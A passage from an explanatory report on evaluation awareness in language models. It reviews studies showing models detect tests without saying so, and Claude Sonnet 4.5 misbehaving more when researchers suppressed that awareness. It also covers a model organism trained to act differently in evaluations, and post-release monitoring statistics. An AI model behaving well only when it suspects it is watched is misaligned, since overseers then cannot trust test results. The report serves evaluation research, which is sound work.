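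*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for awareness of being tested that models don't express. It measured the internal activations of six open models along a direction meant to separate tests from real use. In each model's best layer, a random real prompt scored closer to real use than a random test prompt did more than 70% of the time (chance is 50%). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The internal score also hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

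These results show that a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one. They are weaker evidence that the models believed they were being tested, because the real prompts came from WildChat and the test prompts from a benchmark on honesty. The measurement may therefore partly reflect differences in topic and style.

Researchers can study a model's unspoken awareness of being tested more directly if they know what it will do when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. If the model adds them without mentioning a test, it has probably still recognised one. The method depends on this trained habit, which ordinary models don't have.

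### Whether it behaves differently

Comparing transcripts in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't gives weak evidence of how suspecting a test affects the model's behavior. A blatantly harmful request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse, even if the suspicion doesn't affect the refusal. Experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the request the same give better evidence.

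Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested made them act covertly and harmfully more often, while adding it made them do so less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic. When researchers there altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress this awareness, in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

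*Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how models' own values bias their answers, describes a simpler experiment. The researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour, and almost all the models then gave less biased answers. This shows that models respond to being told about a test, but not that they had been suppressing bias in the tests without the note. The researchers read the result as evidence that the models had not already been acting on an unstated awareness of being tested, because if they had, the note would have changed little.

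Other experiments found much less of an effect. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Knecht and colleagues added and removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models, which changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Kaplan checked whether his most test-like questions had hidden the effects of harmful training, and found that the model's answers to them had changed at least as much as its answers to the others.

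The kind of test a model suspects may explain some of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned the first way. This is a correlation, but it suggests that awareness of a test could make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. If the model looked more dangerous, the second factor would be negative and the test would overestimate the failure rate.

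Suppressing awareness inside the model may also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues altered activations strongly, one of their models sometimes gave empty answers. An evaluator who finds more misbehaviour after such a change has to show that damage to the model did not cause it.

The evidence supports a real effect in some models and scenarios, but it does not support a general correction to test results. In one case that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic chose the main examples in its study of misbehaving agents from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but considers this far from sufficient.

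Deployment simulation avoids the question for ordinary use. If the model takes simulated and real conversations for tests about equally often, the first factor is close to zero and the second hardly matters. In the example above, if the model detected a test 2.6 times as often in simulation as in real use, the simulation would measure 0.87% instead of 0.95%. But evaluators can't get some scenarios from ordinary traffic, such as an agent discovering a chance to sabotage its company. They have to invent these, and GPT-5.2 showed the most awareness in such tests.

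### Monitoring after release

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that governments should strengthen the safeguards that apply after release because models can recognise pre-release tests. Monitoring after release is also the only way to notice most of the other changes described here, and it needs two kinds of measurement. The company can send a fixed set of prompts to the live product every week, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the model or the product around it. It can also grade a random sample of that week's real conversations, whose failure rate reflects changes in users as well. If the failure rate rises in real conversations but stays level on the fixed prompts, the mix of conversations has probably changed, or users have found prompts that the fixed set lacks.

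Before interpreting any difference, the company needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan's method checks this with a null test, in which evaluators compare two independent samples from the same model. The method can detect shifts of a few percentage points in how a model answers pointed questions. That would help the company notice an unannounced update, but it is far too coarse for failures that occur in 30 of every 100,000 conversations.

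Failures that rare require a large sample. In the example about medicines, the rate rose from 29.8 to 69.4 per 100,000. If the company grades 5,000 real conversations a week, it expects 1.5 failures a week before the change and 3.5 after it. An alarm set to sound at five or more failures would go off by mistake in about 2% of weeks. It would have only a 27% chance of detecting the rise in any given week, and a 71% chance of detecting it within four weeks. With 100,000 conversations a week and an alarm at 45 failures, the company would almost certainly notice the rise in the first week.

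A company that tracks many categories will also get more false alarms. If each of 20 independent categories has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, there will be at least one in 18% of weeks. Companies usually check a new sample before doing anything expensive, although a possible catastrophe may justify acting at once.

Anthropic's account of its three faults shows why a company also needs an exact record of its own changes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, but it did not connect the two at first. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users, and it still asks users to report problems.

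Repeating the original test in full makes sense before any planned change to the model, its tools or its memory, because monitoring can detect harm only after it has begun. For smaller changes, the company can run the fixed prompts first, then a larger test if they show a difference. It should replace some of these prompts from time to time, since developers may have trained the model on them or tuned the product until it passed. Outside evaluators can repeat their own prompts on the public product but can't grade a random sample of its conversations, so it is easier for them to notice that a model has changed than to tell how much the change affects users.
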